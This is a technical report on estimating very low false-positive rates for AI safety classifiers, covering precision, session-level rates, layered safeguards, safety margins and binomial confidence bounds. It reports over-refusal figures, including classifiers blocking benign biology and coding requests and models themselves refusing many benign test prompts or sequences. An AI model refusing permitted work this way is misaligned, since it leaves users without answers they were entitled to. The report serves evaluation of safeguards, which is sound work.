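# Estimating Very Low False-Positive Rates for AI Safety Classifiers

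## What the false-positive rate of a safety classifier measures

A safety classifier automatically reads the requests people send to an AI model, or the model's answers, and flags those it scores as dangerous. AI developers run these classifiers alongside their models to keep the models from helping anyone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The classifiers miss some dangerous items (false negatives) and flag some harmless ones (false positives, or false alarms). The false-positive rate, or FPR, is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags.

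Developers publish very low false-positive rates. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported 0.38% in 2025 and 0.05% for the system that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. Rates this low are hard to check. Someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests to a classifier with an FPR of 0.05% will, more often than not, see no false alarms. More than a third of the time, a classifier with twice that FPR would also raise no false alarms.

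### What happens to a flagged request

A written policy defines what counts as "dangerous". For the classifiers in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the policy is a "constitution", a list of principles that sorts content into permitted and forbidden classes. For example, it permits recipes for mustard but forbids recipes for mustard gas. From here on, an item is harmful if the policy forbids it and benign otherwise.

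In this report, a request counts as flagged whether the system blocks, refuses or reroutes it. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has biology classifiers. When one fires, the system sends the request to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains. The user sees a notice, and the answer is labeled with the name of the model that wrote it. The rest of the conversation stays with Opus 5 unless the user switches back, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. Other flags block the request without a fallback answer. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* notes that this happens when Opus 5's classifiers identify a request as an attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning.

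In Cunningham and colleagues' system, a first classifier that uses little computation checks all traffic and refers about 5.5% of it to a second classifier that uses more. Only the combined score of the two can lead to a refusal. Out of a million queries, about 55,000 would go to the second stage and about 500 would end in refusal. The first stage can therefore raise many false alarms that users never notice, though each one requires extra computation. An FPR is hard to interpret without knowing whether it counts referrals or refusals.

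False alarms mostly harm the person who made the request, who gets a weaker answer or none. Sometimes the trigger is material the user never typed, since the checks on Claude models also cover files, web search results and stored memory. Anthropic also charges for requests that its biology classifiers stop before any output appears. It does this to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and adds that biology is among the categories where its false-positive rates are lowest. Professional biologists lose more than casual users do, because Anthropic advises against using Fable 5 for biology research or drug development at all. Programmers are affected too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that a new cybersecurity classifier flags benign requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Outside evaluators also have trouble. Several organisations could not fully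 test Fable 5 because the system refused some of their prompts or sent them to a weaker model, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, a June 2026 report from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

Anthropic accepted much of this on purpose. It sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are likely benign, because requiring requests to look very clearly safe makes it harder for a dangerous one to get through. It calls this band of requests the "safety margin", and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Requests in the margin are false positives in the ordinary sense, since the classifier blocks them even though the policy does not forbid them.

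It is harder to decide whether a flag on a dual-use request is a false positive. A vaccine researcher who asks how to grow a pathogen may be honest, yet Anthropic intends its classifier to flag the question. If the policy covers the question, the flag is correct and does not count towards the FPR. Under a policy that covered all of virology, a classifier could block every honest virologist and still have an FPR of zero. Anthropic uses the term inconsistently. It defines false positives as flags on "out-of-scope content", but it also applies the term to the legitimate biology users it knowingly shut out at launch, when it blocked almost all biology queries. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules to exempt benign uses in more detail and retrained the classifier, and biology-related fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. Some of that fall may come from the classifier applying its rules more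 accurately and some from the rules being narrower, but only the first is an improvement in the FPR as defined here.

### A million exchanges

The remaining definitions are easiest to understand in whole numbers. *Simple tools for understanding risks* (Gigerenzer and Edwards, 2003) lists conditional probabilities (the chance of one thing given another) among the most confusing ways to present medical statistics, and nearly every rate in this field is a conditional probability. The invented example used here has 1,000,000 exchanges, each consisting of one request and its answer. Of these, 100 are harmful, and the classifier catches 95 of them. Its FPR is 0.1%, and the number of false alarms is rounded to the nearest whole number.

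| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Benign | 1,000 | 998,900 | 999,900 |
| Total | 1,095 | 998,905 | 1,000,000 |

Prevalence is the share of all exchanges that are harmful, here 100 in a million, or 0.01%. The FPR is calculated from the benign row alone, which has 1,000 flags among 999,900 exchanges. The flag rate is calculated from the bottom row, which combines harmful and benign exchanges and has 1,095 flags in a million exchanges, or about 0.11%. Classifier precision is calculated from the first column and is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful, here 95 out of 1,095, or about 9%.

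The compliance rate is the share of benign requests that the system answers, which is one minus the system's FPR. In the table it is 99.9%, assuming the model answers everything the classifier lets through. Models also refuse some requests themselves, so the compliance rate users experience can be lower than one minus the classifier's FPR. The rate also depends on whether an answer from a substitute model counts, which it does not under the definition of a flag given above.

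Precision is only about 9%, even though the classifier catches 95% of harmful exchanges and wrongly flags just one benign exchange in a thousand. This is because there are almost 10,000 benign exchanges for every harmful one, so the false alarms far outnumber the harmful exchanges caught. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges would raise precision only from 8.7% to 9.1%. Changing the FPR has a much larger effect. At an FPR of 1%, there would be about 10,000 false alarms and precision would be under 1%. At 0.01%, there would be about 100 false alarms and roughly half of all flags would be right. As a rough guide, the FPR of a good classifier has to be about as small as the prevalence of harmful exchanges before a flag is as likely to be right as wrong.

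How much a low precision matters depends on what the developer does with the flags. If a flag only reroutes one answer, the FPR matters more to benign users. Someone who sends 50 benign requests a day would get a false alarm about every 20 days at an FPR of 0.1%, and every other day at 1%. If the developer suspends accounts over a flag, or pays staff to read the flagged exchanges, precision matters more, because ten of every eleven flags in the table fall on users who did nothing the policy forbids.

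False alarms fall more heavily on some users than others, which neither calculation accounts for. Suppose that 5,000 of the benign exchanges in the table are about biology and that 900 of the 1,000 false alarms occur in them. The FPR is then 18% for biology questions and about 0.01% for everything else. The overall FPR of 0.1% is correct, but it is far from the rate for either group. The launch of Fable 5 is an extreme example of how a system can stop almost every biology question and still have a low overall flag rate if few people ask about biology.

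### From the flag rate to the false-positive rate

A developer can easily count flags because the system logs them. Counting false alarms directly is impractical across a million exchanges, because someone would have to read them and decide which are benign. An identity relates the number of false alarms to the number of flags.

The number of false alarms is the number of flags times the share of flags that are wrong, and that share is one minus the classifier precision. The number of benign exchanges is the number of all exchanges times one minus the prevalence. The FPR is the first of these divided by the second, and since flags divided by all exchanges is simply the flag rate,

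FPR = flag rate × (1 − classifier precision) / (1 − prevalence).

With the numbers in the table, 0.1095% × 0.913 / 0.9999 gives 0.1%, as it should.

When harm is rare, the denominator is so close to one that it hardly matters, and in the table it changes the result by only one part in 10,000. The FPR is then almost equal to the flag rate times the share of flags that are wrong. Because that share cannot exceed one, the FPR can exceed the flag rate only very slightly. If the classifier does better than chance, the FPR is always below the flag rate, because harmful exchanges are more common among the flagged ones than in the traffic as a whole. Precision therefore exceeds prevalence, which makes the fraction in the identity less than one.

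A developer can use the flag rate as an approximate upper bound on the FPR without labeling any exchanges. If the system flags 0.11% of mostly benign traffic, the FPR on that traffic is at most about 0.11%, whatever the precision. To claim a lower FPR, the developer has to measure the precision, which is the share of flags that were correct. At a precision of 9%, the FPR is 91% of the flag rate, close to the upper bound, but at a precision of 80% it would be only a fifth of the flag rate.

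Published reports sometimes present a flag rate as an FPR. Cunningham and colleagues define their 0.05% as the proportion of queries refused, which is a flag rate, but Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary of the same work, presents it as the refusal rate on harmless queries. On ordinary traffic this matters little, because any error would overstate the FPR. It would be serious on a test set with many harmful items. If half the items are harmful, a flag rate of 48% is compatible with an FPR of zero or with one close to 48%.

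### What an upper bound means

So far the rates have come from a complete count. In practice an evaluator sees only a sample, and chance affects what it contains. A fair coin tossed ten times gives exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. The difference between the rate in the sample and the true rate is called sampling error. It is most misleading when the event is rare, because the most likely result of a short test is that the event never happens.

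Suppose a surgeon has done 20 operations of one kind and no patient has died. The observed death rate is zero, but the true risk may be higher. If the true risk were 5% per operation, a run of 20 without a death would still occur 36% of the time, so the record does not rule out 5%. At a risk of 10%, such a run would occur 12% of the time, and at 14%, about one time in 20. By convention, 14% is called the upper bound at 95% confidence, because at any higher risk a record this good would occur less than one time in 20. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember the rule of three, which gives a quick estimate of this bound, whenever they read of a complication rate of zero.

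Hospital data support this caution. In *The Zero Mortality Paradox in Surgery* (2008), Dimick and Welch used Medicare records on five high-risk operations to identify hospitals that had reported no deaths from a given operation over three years. In the following year, these hospitals' death rates were not significantly lower than other hospitals' for four of the operations, and were clearly higher for the fifth. For abdominal aortic aneurysm repair, one of the four, the rate was 6.3%, against 5.8% elsewhere. For the fifth, the removal of pancreatic cancers, it was 11.2%, against 8.7%. The medical news site MDedge reported that the hospitals with no deaths had handled fewer cases, and a hospital with fewer cases is more likely to record no deaths by chance.

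An evaluator who runs a batch of benign prompts through a classifier and sees no flags has not shown that the false-positive rate is zero. The result is best reported as a 95% upper confidence bound, alongside the observed rate of zero. The 95% describes the method rather than any particular result. If an evaluator computes many such bounds, at most about one in 20 will fall below the true rate. The bound accounts only for chance in which prompts were sampled. If the prompts were easier than real traffic, or if reviewers mislabelled them, the true rate can be above the bound however many prompts were tested.

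Sampling error also affects the two quantities in the identity, flag rate and precision, very differently. Flater (2019), in *Unreliable evidence in binary classification problems*, a technical note from the US standards institute NIST, considers a test that returns a single positive result, which is correct. The estimated precision is 100%, but its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 100%. A larger sample would not narrow that interval if it still contained only one positive, because precision depends only on the positive results. A developer with heavy traffic and few flags has much the same problem. It can estimate the flag rate closely from its logs, but its estimate of precision, and any claim that the FPR is well below the flag rate, depends on only a few cases.

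## Stating the claim before measuring it

A testable claim about a false-positive rate specifies the population of traffic, the unit counted, the boundary of the system, the definition of benign, the limit that the rate should stay under, and the confidence attached to that limit. Without these details, two competent evaluators could test the claim "Our classifier has a false-positive rate of 0.05%" on different traffic, count different things, and get figures a hundred times apart. The developer should write down all six items before looking at any results, because any item left open can be chosen afterwards to make the results look better.

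### The population of traffic

A classifier's FPR depends on the traffic it is measured on. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of several systems so that each refused 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. On Anthropic's production traffic, three of these systems refused 0.073%, 0.038% and 0.036%. Using the WildChat figure for production would have overstated the refusal rate by up to a factor of about three.

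The gap can be much wider. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, sent thousands of public test prompts to Claude Opus 5 and recorded which ones Anthropic's classifier stopped. The classifier stopped none of the 300 prompts in OKTest and 17.4% of the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench-Hard, although the prompts in both sets are labelled benign. The rate also depends on the format of the traffic. *PGuard* (2026), which describes a guardrail for models that handle images as well as text, reports that its variants stop 3.69% to 5.05% of benign text queries on average, but only 0.11% to 0.60% of benign multimodal ones.

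A claim therefore has to specify the product, users, languages and period it covers, and list any exclusions. The 0.38% figure in *Constitutional Classifiers* comes from 5,000 conversations by free and Pro users of Claude.ai. It does not cover companies that use the model through the API, whose requests may be quite different. A developer who wants to make a promise to biologists needs a separate figure for biology questions.

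### Exchanges, sessions and users

The same false alarms give very different rates depending on what the evaluator counts. Let *p* be the FPR per exchange, and take a session of *k* exchanges, all benign. Each exchange passes without a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*. If the errors are independent, all *k* pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance of at least one false alarm in the session is

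session FPR = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

At an FPR of 0.05% per exchange, a session of 100 exchanges has a 4.9% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9995^100). The chance is 0.5% for a session of ten exchanges and 39% for one of 1,000. For short sessions, multiplying the FPR by the number of exchanges comes close (it gives 5% for the session of 100). To keep the chance at 1% over 100 exchanges, a developer would need an FPR of about 0.01% per exchange.

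The formula treats a session as flagged if the classifier flags anything in it. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) uses the same convention. It gives each session the highest risk score among its turns and counts a harmless session as a false positive if that score exceeds the threshold.

False positives can also be counted over units smaller than the exchange. The output classifier in *Constitutional Classifiers* scores an answer at every token (a word or a piece of one) and stops the answer as soon as one score crosses the threshold, so an answer of 1,000 tokens has 1,000 chances of a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues smooth the scores over neighbouring tokens so that a single high score does not stop a harmless answer. A false-positive rate per token would look very small, but users could not tell from it how often harmless answers are stopped.

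The weak assumption in the session formula is that false alarms are independent across exchanges. They tend to cluster, because whatever triggered the classifier once is often still present in the next exchange. For example, a toxicology student may ask several toxicology questions in a row. And if the classifier evaluates each answer together with the earlier conversation, a paragraph that triggered one false alarm remains in its input and can trigger more.

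Clustering lowers the session figure. Imagine 10,000 benign sessions of 100 exchanges each, a million exchanges in all, with 500 false alarms. If the false alarms fall at random, they touch about 488 sessions, which is the 4.9% from the formula. If every affected session has five of them, they touch only 100 sessions, or 1%. In the extreme case, where the classifier flags every exchange in a few unlucky sessions and none elsewhere, they touch five sessions, and the session FPR is 0.05%, the same as the rate per exchange. In general,

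session FPR = *k* × *p* / *m*,

where *m* is the average number of false alarms in a session that has any.

Jordan offers some evidence of how strong the clustering can be, although it concerns refusals that the models wrote themselves, not classifier flags. He took prompts from outside the harmful sets that a model had refused once and asked each one four more times in fresh conversations. Opus 5's first refusals were usually stable, and only 30 of the 297 prompts with usable results drew a mixture of refusals and answers. The exact share depends heavily on how replies are counted when the two automated judges disagreed, and Jordan advises reading it as an order of magnitude. Still, errors this repeatable are far from independent, and a user who slightly rephrases a question may well get the same false alarm.

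The false-positive rate (FPR) per exchange does not determine the rate per session, so an evaluator who wants the session FPR should sample sessions and count the affected ones. The session FPR does not measure how many false alarms each affected session contains. If 500 false alarms fall in 100 sessions, they affect fewer people than if they fall in 488, but each affected person has a much worse time.

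Published figures mix these units. The 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* is an increase in refusals across a sample of conversations, while the 0.05% from Cunningham and colleagues is a share of queries. If a conversation had eight independent exchanges, 0.05% per exchange would come to about 0.4% per conversation, close to the older figure. The newer system may well be better, but we can't tell by how much from these two numbers alone. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5, under 5% of sessions, could likewise come from an excellent classifier if sessions are long or a mediocre one if they are short.

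### The boundary of the system

Most deployed systems have several components that can stop a request, and a claim has to state which of them it covers.

When an input classifier reads the request, an output classifier reads the answer, and either can block the exchange (an "or" combination), the combined FPR is at least the larger of the two rates and at most their sum. If the input classifier flags 0.03% of benign exchanges and the output classifier flags 0.04%, the combined rate lies between 0.04% and 0.07%. It is 0.04% if the output classifier also flags every exchange that the input classifier flags, and 0.07% if the two never flag the same exchange. If their errors are independent, the combined rate is almost exactly the sum, because overlaps are extremely rare at rates this low.

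*PGuard* reports separate rates for queries and responses, with 2.32% to 2.80% of benign text responses stopped on average. A variant at the top of both ranges, 5.05% for queries and 2.80% for responses, would stop between 5.05% and 7.85% of benign exchanges if the queries and responses come from comparable traffic. The combined rate can also grow with the number of classifiers. Ten separate classifiers for ten kinds of danger, each with an FPR of 0.05%, can together stop up to 0.5% of benign exchanges, even though a developer could truthfully advertise 0.05% for each.

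In a cascade, by contrast, a second classifier checks what the first one flags, and the system blocks an exchange only if both flag it. The combined FPR cannot exceed the smaller of the two rates. It equals the first classifier's FPR multiplied by the share of its false alarms that the second one confirms. That share is usually much higher than the second classifier's FPR on ordinary traffic, because the benign exchanges that reach it are the ones suspicious enough for the first to flag. Simply multiplying the two classifiers' FPRs would again assume independence and usually give too low a figure.

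Multiplying the stages' flag rates can give an estimate that is far too low, as it did for one cascade that Cunningham and colleagues tested. The first stage sent roughly 10% of traffic to a second classifier, which they had set to flag 0.1% of WildChat when working alone. Multiplying these rates gives 0.01%, but the cascade refused 0.036% of production traffic. A single classifier with the same WildChat setting refused 0.038%, so the first stage seems to have saved computation without removing many flags. The comparison is rough, because the two systems used different underlying models and some of the flags were presumably correct. Their final system differs from a pure cascade because it decides on the combined score, so a high first-stage score can cause it to flag an exchange that the second classifier alone would have let through.

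Classifier FPR does not count the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, Jordan found that Anthropic's classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5 and the model itself refused a further 6.2%, so the classifier accounted for about three quarters of the refusals a user would have seen. Claude Haiku 4.5 had no classifier blocks in the same test, which gives it a classifier FPR of zero, but the model refused 32.8% of the prompts.

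Attribution of false positives also depends on the order in which the components run. *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail* (2026) tested an external filter called Jev, which blocked 24 benign prompts. The model behind it refused another three. The model never received the 24 blocked prompts, so these counts don't show how many of them it would have refused anyway.

This leaves three defensible numbers. Suppose that a model on its own refuses 300 of 100,000 benign exchanges, and that a classifier placed in front of it flags 100, of which 50 are among those 300. The classifier's FPR is 0.1%, the increase in refusals it causes is 0.05%, and the total share of benign exchanges that go unanswered is 0.35%. Developers deciding whether to switch the classifier on will want to know the increase, but the total is the rate that users experience. When choosing thresholds, *Constitutional Classifiers* capped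 the increase over an unguarded model at 0.5 percentage points for multi-turn WildChat conversations, but capped the full system's FPR at 5% for single-turn ones.

Dropping the model's refusals from the count is harder to defend. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening biological sequences for hazards, and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 37.6% of the benign sequences. One scoring convention removes these cases from both the numerator and the denominator. Another counts each as a hazard call, which puts the FPR at 37.6% or more. The model declined toxins more than twice as often as benign sequences, so the cases that remain after dropping refusals are not a fair sample of either.

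A claim about what users experience needs an end-to-end test, in which the evaluator sends benign requests through the whole system as deployed and counts every one that doesn't get a proper answer. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and gave 100 matched benign prompts to each safeguard separately and then to the full stack. In the separate tests, 60 of the prompts were refused at least once. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that had passed every separate test.

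Two of the safeguards change the model's input. One adds instructions that make refusal more likely, and the other replaces the prompt with a vote over garbled copies. In the assembled system, the remaining safeguards therefore receive different input from what Alotaibi and Ahmed had tested them on. These refusal rates are far higher than anything in production, and the model is old, so the size of the gap will not carry over to current systems, but the same mechanism could operate wherever one component changes another's input. The combined rate is at most the sum of the components' rates inside the assembled system, but it can exceed the sum of rates measured in separate tests if the components behaved differently there.

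Sometimes the components can only be tested separately, for example because different teams or companies run them. If the components do not alter each other's behaviour, the evaluator can add their upper bounds, but each bound needs a higher confidence level than the sum. With two 95% bounds, the chance that at least one falls below its true rate can reach 10%, so their sum has only 90% confidence. Using two 97.5% bounds restores 95% confidence for the sum. With *m* components, each bound may fail at most 5%/*m* of the time.

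Adding separate bounds for each classifier can give a much looser bound than testing the assembled system. Suppose each of two classifiers flags none of 10,000 benign exchanges. The 97.5% upper bound on each false-positive rate is 0.037%, and the sum is 0.074%. If the assembled system flags none of 10,000 benign exchanges in a single test, its 95% upper bound is 0.030%, less than half that sum.

### Harmless intent, harmless content and the policy

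People who call a blocked request "benign" may mean that the user had no bad purpose, that the answer could not do much damage, or that the developer's policy does not cover the request. Often all three are true, as when a programmer asks for help with a broken web form. Anthropic's rules for Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers include several cases where only some of them are true.

| Request | Harmless intent | Harmless content | Outside the cybersecurity policy |
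|---|---|---|---|
| A tester hired by a bank asks for a working exploit | Yes | No | No |
| A would-be intruder asks how firms manage software updates | No | Yes | Yes |
| A fraudster asks for a scam letter with no malware involved | No | No | Yes |

In its post on these classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into prohibited use, high-risk dual use, low-risk dual use and benign use. Exploit development falls under high-risk dual use. Anthropic acknowledges that security professionals routinely do this work, and that only who does it and with what authorization separates legitimate cases from harmful ones. It still intends to block exploit development until it can better confirm who is asking. It classifies patch management as benign. Fraud without a cyber element is out of scope for these classifiers, though Anthropic uses others to block some out-of-scope topics. Flagging the scam letter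 would therefore be an error under the cybersecurity classifier's own policy, though hardly anyone would complain.

Intent matters most to the user, but an evaluator usually cannot determine it from the text. Whether the content is harmless is easier to judge from the text, although expert reviewers often disagree about dual-use requests. The policy is the most workable standard for an FPR because it is written down and two reviewers can apply the same version, so "benign" here means "not covered by the policy". The reviewers must apply the policy independently of the classifier. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), a description of a commercial guardrail for AI agents, warns against treating agreement with the policy currently running as ground truth.

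The drawback is that blocking the bank's tester or the honest virologist no longer counts towards the FPR. A developer who adopts the policy definition should report a second figure for honest users whom the policy shuts out, or at least state plainly that the claim excludes them. The claim should also name the policy version, since the boundary can move. Anthropic notes that its examples describe current intended behaviour and may change with feedback.

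### Blocks inside the safety margin

The policy definition still leaves one group in dispute, the likely benign requests that Anthropic deliberately blocks as its "safety margin". In cybersecurity, this margin overlaps considerably with low-risk dual use, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but says it still blocks a large fraction of them. The margin also includes some benign use, so a request as ordinary as debugging could be blocked.

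One can argue that these blocks are not false positives, because the classifier is behaving as intended. A rate that combines deliberate blocks with mistakes could mislead the engineers who act on it, since they can correct mistakes by retraining the classifier but have to accept more risk to narrow an overly wide margin.

One reason to count these blocks as false positives is that the user asked for something the policy permits and did not get it. Anthropic counts them, and explains that a larger margin means a higher rate of false positives. Excluding them would also be easy to abuse. Almost any false alarm sits near the boundary of something dangerous, so a developer could assign embarrassing ones to the margin after the fact and report an FPR close to zero. Choice and error are also less separate than the opposing argument requires. A margin is necessary only because the classifier cannot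 reliably tell benign requests from dangerous ones, and a more accurate classifier can use a narrower margin. Anthropic attributed its August 2026 reduction of the biology margin partly to a classifier that had become better at drawing this distinction.

Counting margin blocks in the total seems right for any claim addressed to users, but the developer should also report them separately, using a rule fixed in advance. One practical rule compares the threshold the developer would choose without a margin with the stricter one actually in force. A benign request flagged at both thresholds is an ordinary error, and one flagged only at the stricter threshold is a margin block. A developer could then report, for instance, an FPR of 0.08%, with 0.05 percentage points from the margin and 0.03 from ordinary errors. The developer also needs to decide how to count low-risk dual-use requests, because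 a policy that allows many of them and blocks many others does not settle whether a given block is wrong. It can treat all of them as benign, treat none of them as benign, or measure them as a separate stratum.

### The limit and the confidence

"The false-positive rate (FPR) is at most 0.1%" is a claim about all traffic that test results can provide evidence against, whereas "we observed 0.05%" only describes a sample. The developer should choose the limit before seeing the data, based on what it would mean for users, and set it somewhat above the expected rate, because a classifier whose true FPR is 0.1% will rarely pass a test of whether its FPR is below 0.1%.

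The confidence level sets how strict the test is. At 95%, a system whose true rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. Here is an invented example of a complete claim.

> During the four weeks after release, at most 0.1% of benign exchanges with Model M will fail to get an answer from Model M (one-sided 95% confidence). An exchange is one request with its answer. The claim covers exchanges in English by free and paying users in the chat application, but not in the programming interface or the coding tool. An exchange fails if the input classifier, the output classifier or the model itself blocks or refuses it, or if the system sends it to another model. We will test the whole system as users encounter it. An exchange is benign if version 3 of our usage policy does not cover it, whatever the user's purpose. Experts who cannot see the system's decision will judge this. For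 this claim, we treat low-risk dual-use requests as benign. Blocks inside the safety margin count towards the 0.1%. These are benign exchanges that our classifiers flag at the threshold in force but would pass at the no-margin threshold we recorded before release. We will also report these blocks, the failure rate for biology questions and the share of benign sessions with at least one failure as separate figures, but we claim no limit for any of the three.

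## How many benign examples a claim needs

To support the 0.1% claim about Model M at 95% confidence, an evaluator needs at least 2,995 benign exchanges if every one gets a proper answer, and about 4,740 if one fails. Both numbers come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible count of false alarms in *n* independent examples that all have the same probability *p* of raising one. The examples must also be a random sample of the traffic that the claim covers. Near-duplicates, or several exchanges from one session, reduce the effective sample size, so the sizes below are minimums.

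### The bound after no false alarms

Like the exchanges in a benign session, *n* independent benign examples all pass with probability (1 − *p*)^*n* if the true FPR is *p*. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Solving for *p* gives the bound after *n* clean examples, *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Solving for *n* gives the number of clean examples that a limit requires:

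*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), rounded up,

where ln is the natural logarithm. For a limit of 0.1%, this is −2.9957 / −0.0010005, or 2,994.2, which rounds up to 2,995.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, and ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3, so the bound is close to 3/*n* and the required number of examples is close to 3/*p*. The rule is slightly cautious because it overestimates both. In *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, a talk on testing systems that match fingerprints and other traces, Iyer (2015) considers the rule satisfactory for about 30 or more trials. For ten trials, the rule gives a bound of 30%, while the exact bound is 26%.

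| Compliance rate claimed | FPR limit | Clean examples needed, 95% confidence | Rule of three | Clean examples needed, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 59 | 60 | 90 |
| 99% | 1% | 299 | 300 | 459 |
| 99.5% | 0.5% | 598 | 600 | 919 |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2,995 | 3,000 | 4,603 |
| 99.95% | 0.05% | 5,990 | 6,000 | 9,209 |
| 99.99% | 0.01% | 29,956 | 30,000 | 46,050 |

A limit ten times lower needs ten times as many examples. Raising the confidence level requires far fewer additional examples. Iyer lists the constants that replace the 3 at other confidence levels: 2.3 for 90%, 4.6 for 99% and 6.9 for 99.9%. An evaluator can therefore cut the risk of wrongly passing a classifier from one in 20 to one in 100 by testing about 50% more examples.

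Some published tables give larger numbers because they use two-sided intervals. A two-sided 95% interval leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper end after *n* examples with no false positives is 1 − 0.025^(1/*n*), or about 3.7/*n*. *Detecting a single event*, a handout by Martin Bland, gives an upper limit of 0.37% after 1,000 cases with no event, compared with 0.30% for the one-sided bound. A one-sided bound suits a claim that a rate stays under a limit, because only a rate above the limit would make the claim false, but the evaluator should say which kind of bound the report uses.

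### The exact bound after a few false alarms

The same reasoning applies when a test produces some false alarms, as a large test of a real classifier usually will. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general method in 1934. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution instead of an approximation.

Suppose a classifier flags two of 10,000 benign examples, an observed rate of 0.02%. To find an upper bound on the true rate, the evaluator picks a candidate rate and calculates how often a classifier with that rate would produce two or fewer false alarms. At a true rate of 0.05%, the expected number of false alarms is five, and the chance of two or fewer is about 12%, which is too high to rule out 0.05%. At 0.08%, the expected number is eight and the chance is 1.4%, so the result rules out 0.08%. The upper bound is the rate at which the chance is 5%, here 0.063%,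 or about three times the observed rate.

For *x* false alarms in *n* examples, the equation to solve is

P(0) + P(1) + … + P(*x*) = 0.05,

where P(*i*) is the binomial probability of exactly *i* false alarms at a true rate *p*. When *x* is zero, only the first term remains. That term is (1 − *p*)^*n*, so the zero-error bound is just the simplest case of the exact method.

Most statistical software and spreadsheets can compute the bound directly. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, note that the ends of the Clopper–Pearson interval are percentiles of a beta distribution, a standard distribution for quantities between zero and one. The one-sided 95% bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(*x* + 1, *n* − *x*). For a two-sided 95% interval, the upper end is the 97.5th percentile of the same distribution, and the lower end is the rate at which the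 chance of *x* or more false alarms is 2.5%. For two false alarms in 10,000, this interval runs from 0.0024% to 0.072%.

At rates this low, the bound is close to a constant divided by *n*, as in the rule of three. The constant depends only on the number of false alarms. It is 3.00 for none, 4.74 for one, 6.30 for two and 7.75 for three. To support a limit of 0.1%, an evaluator needs about 4,740 examples to allow one false alarm, 6,290 to allow two and 7,750 to allow three.

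An observed rate below the limit is not enough to prove that the true rate is below it. Berlin (2026), in *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production*, set a credit-card fraud detector to a target FPR of 0.01% and then checked it on 139,315 held-out legitimate transactions. The detector flagged 13 of them, or 0.0093%. The two-sided exact interval runs from 0.0050% to 0.0160%, so the true rate could be well above the target. With that many transactions, proving a limit of 0.01% would require seven or fewer flags.

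### Why approximate intervals can mislead

The interval in most textbooks, often called the normal or Wald interval, is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors:

*p̂* ± 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*),

where *p̂* is the observed rate. If the test produced no false alarms, *p̂* is zero, the whole square root is zero, and the interval runs from 0% to 0%. The formula estimates sampling error from the observed rate, so a rate of zero leads to an estimated error of zero, whether the evaluator tested ten examples or ten million. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, point out this collapse in evaluations of language models, where a model may get every question in a small test right or wrong.

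Bootstrap intervals, which repeatedly resample the observed data and record how much the rate varies, have the same defect. If the data contain no false alarms, neither does any resample, so the rate never varies. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, warns against bootstrap intervals for evaluations with fewer than 100 items. When there are no false alarms, though, a bootstrap is useless even with 10,000 benign examples.

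The normal interval is still unreliable after the first few errors. Brown and colleagues calculated the coverage of a nominal 95% interval, meaning how often it contains the true rate, when that rate is 0.5%. Coverage drops from 94.5% with 591 examples to 79.2% with 592, because at 592 the interval from a sample with exactly one error ends just short of 0.5%, and such samples are common. Coverage then recovers slowly as the sample grows, and falls again to 85.2% at 954 examples.

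Wilson's interval, from 1927, fixes the formula by computing the standard error from each candidate rate instead of the observed one. For a one-sided 95% bound, a candidate rate *p* is in the interval if the observed rate is within 1.645 standard errors of it. With no false alarms, the highest rate in the interval satisfies *p* = 1.645 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which gives about 2.71/*n*.

The Jeffreys interval is Bayesian and starts from a Beta(½, ½) prior distribution, which carries about as much information as half a false alarm in one example. The upper bound is the 95th percentile of Beta(*x* + ½, *n* − *x* + ½), which is about 1.92/*n* when there are no false alarms.

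The table compares one-sided 95% upper bounds from the four methods for a test of 10,000 benign examples.

| False alarms | Observed rate | Normal | Jeffreys | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0.019% | 0.027% | 0.030% |
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.026% | 0.039% | 0.045% | 0.047% |
| 3 | 0.03% | 0.058% | 0.070% | 0.075% | 0.078% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.152% | 0.163% | 0.167% | 0.170% |

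With one false alarm, the normal method gives a smaller upper bound than the exact method gives with none. By ten false alarms, the three better methods give nearly the same bound.

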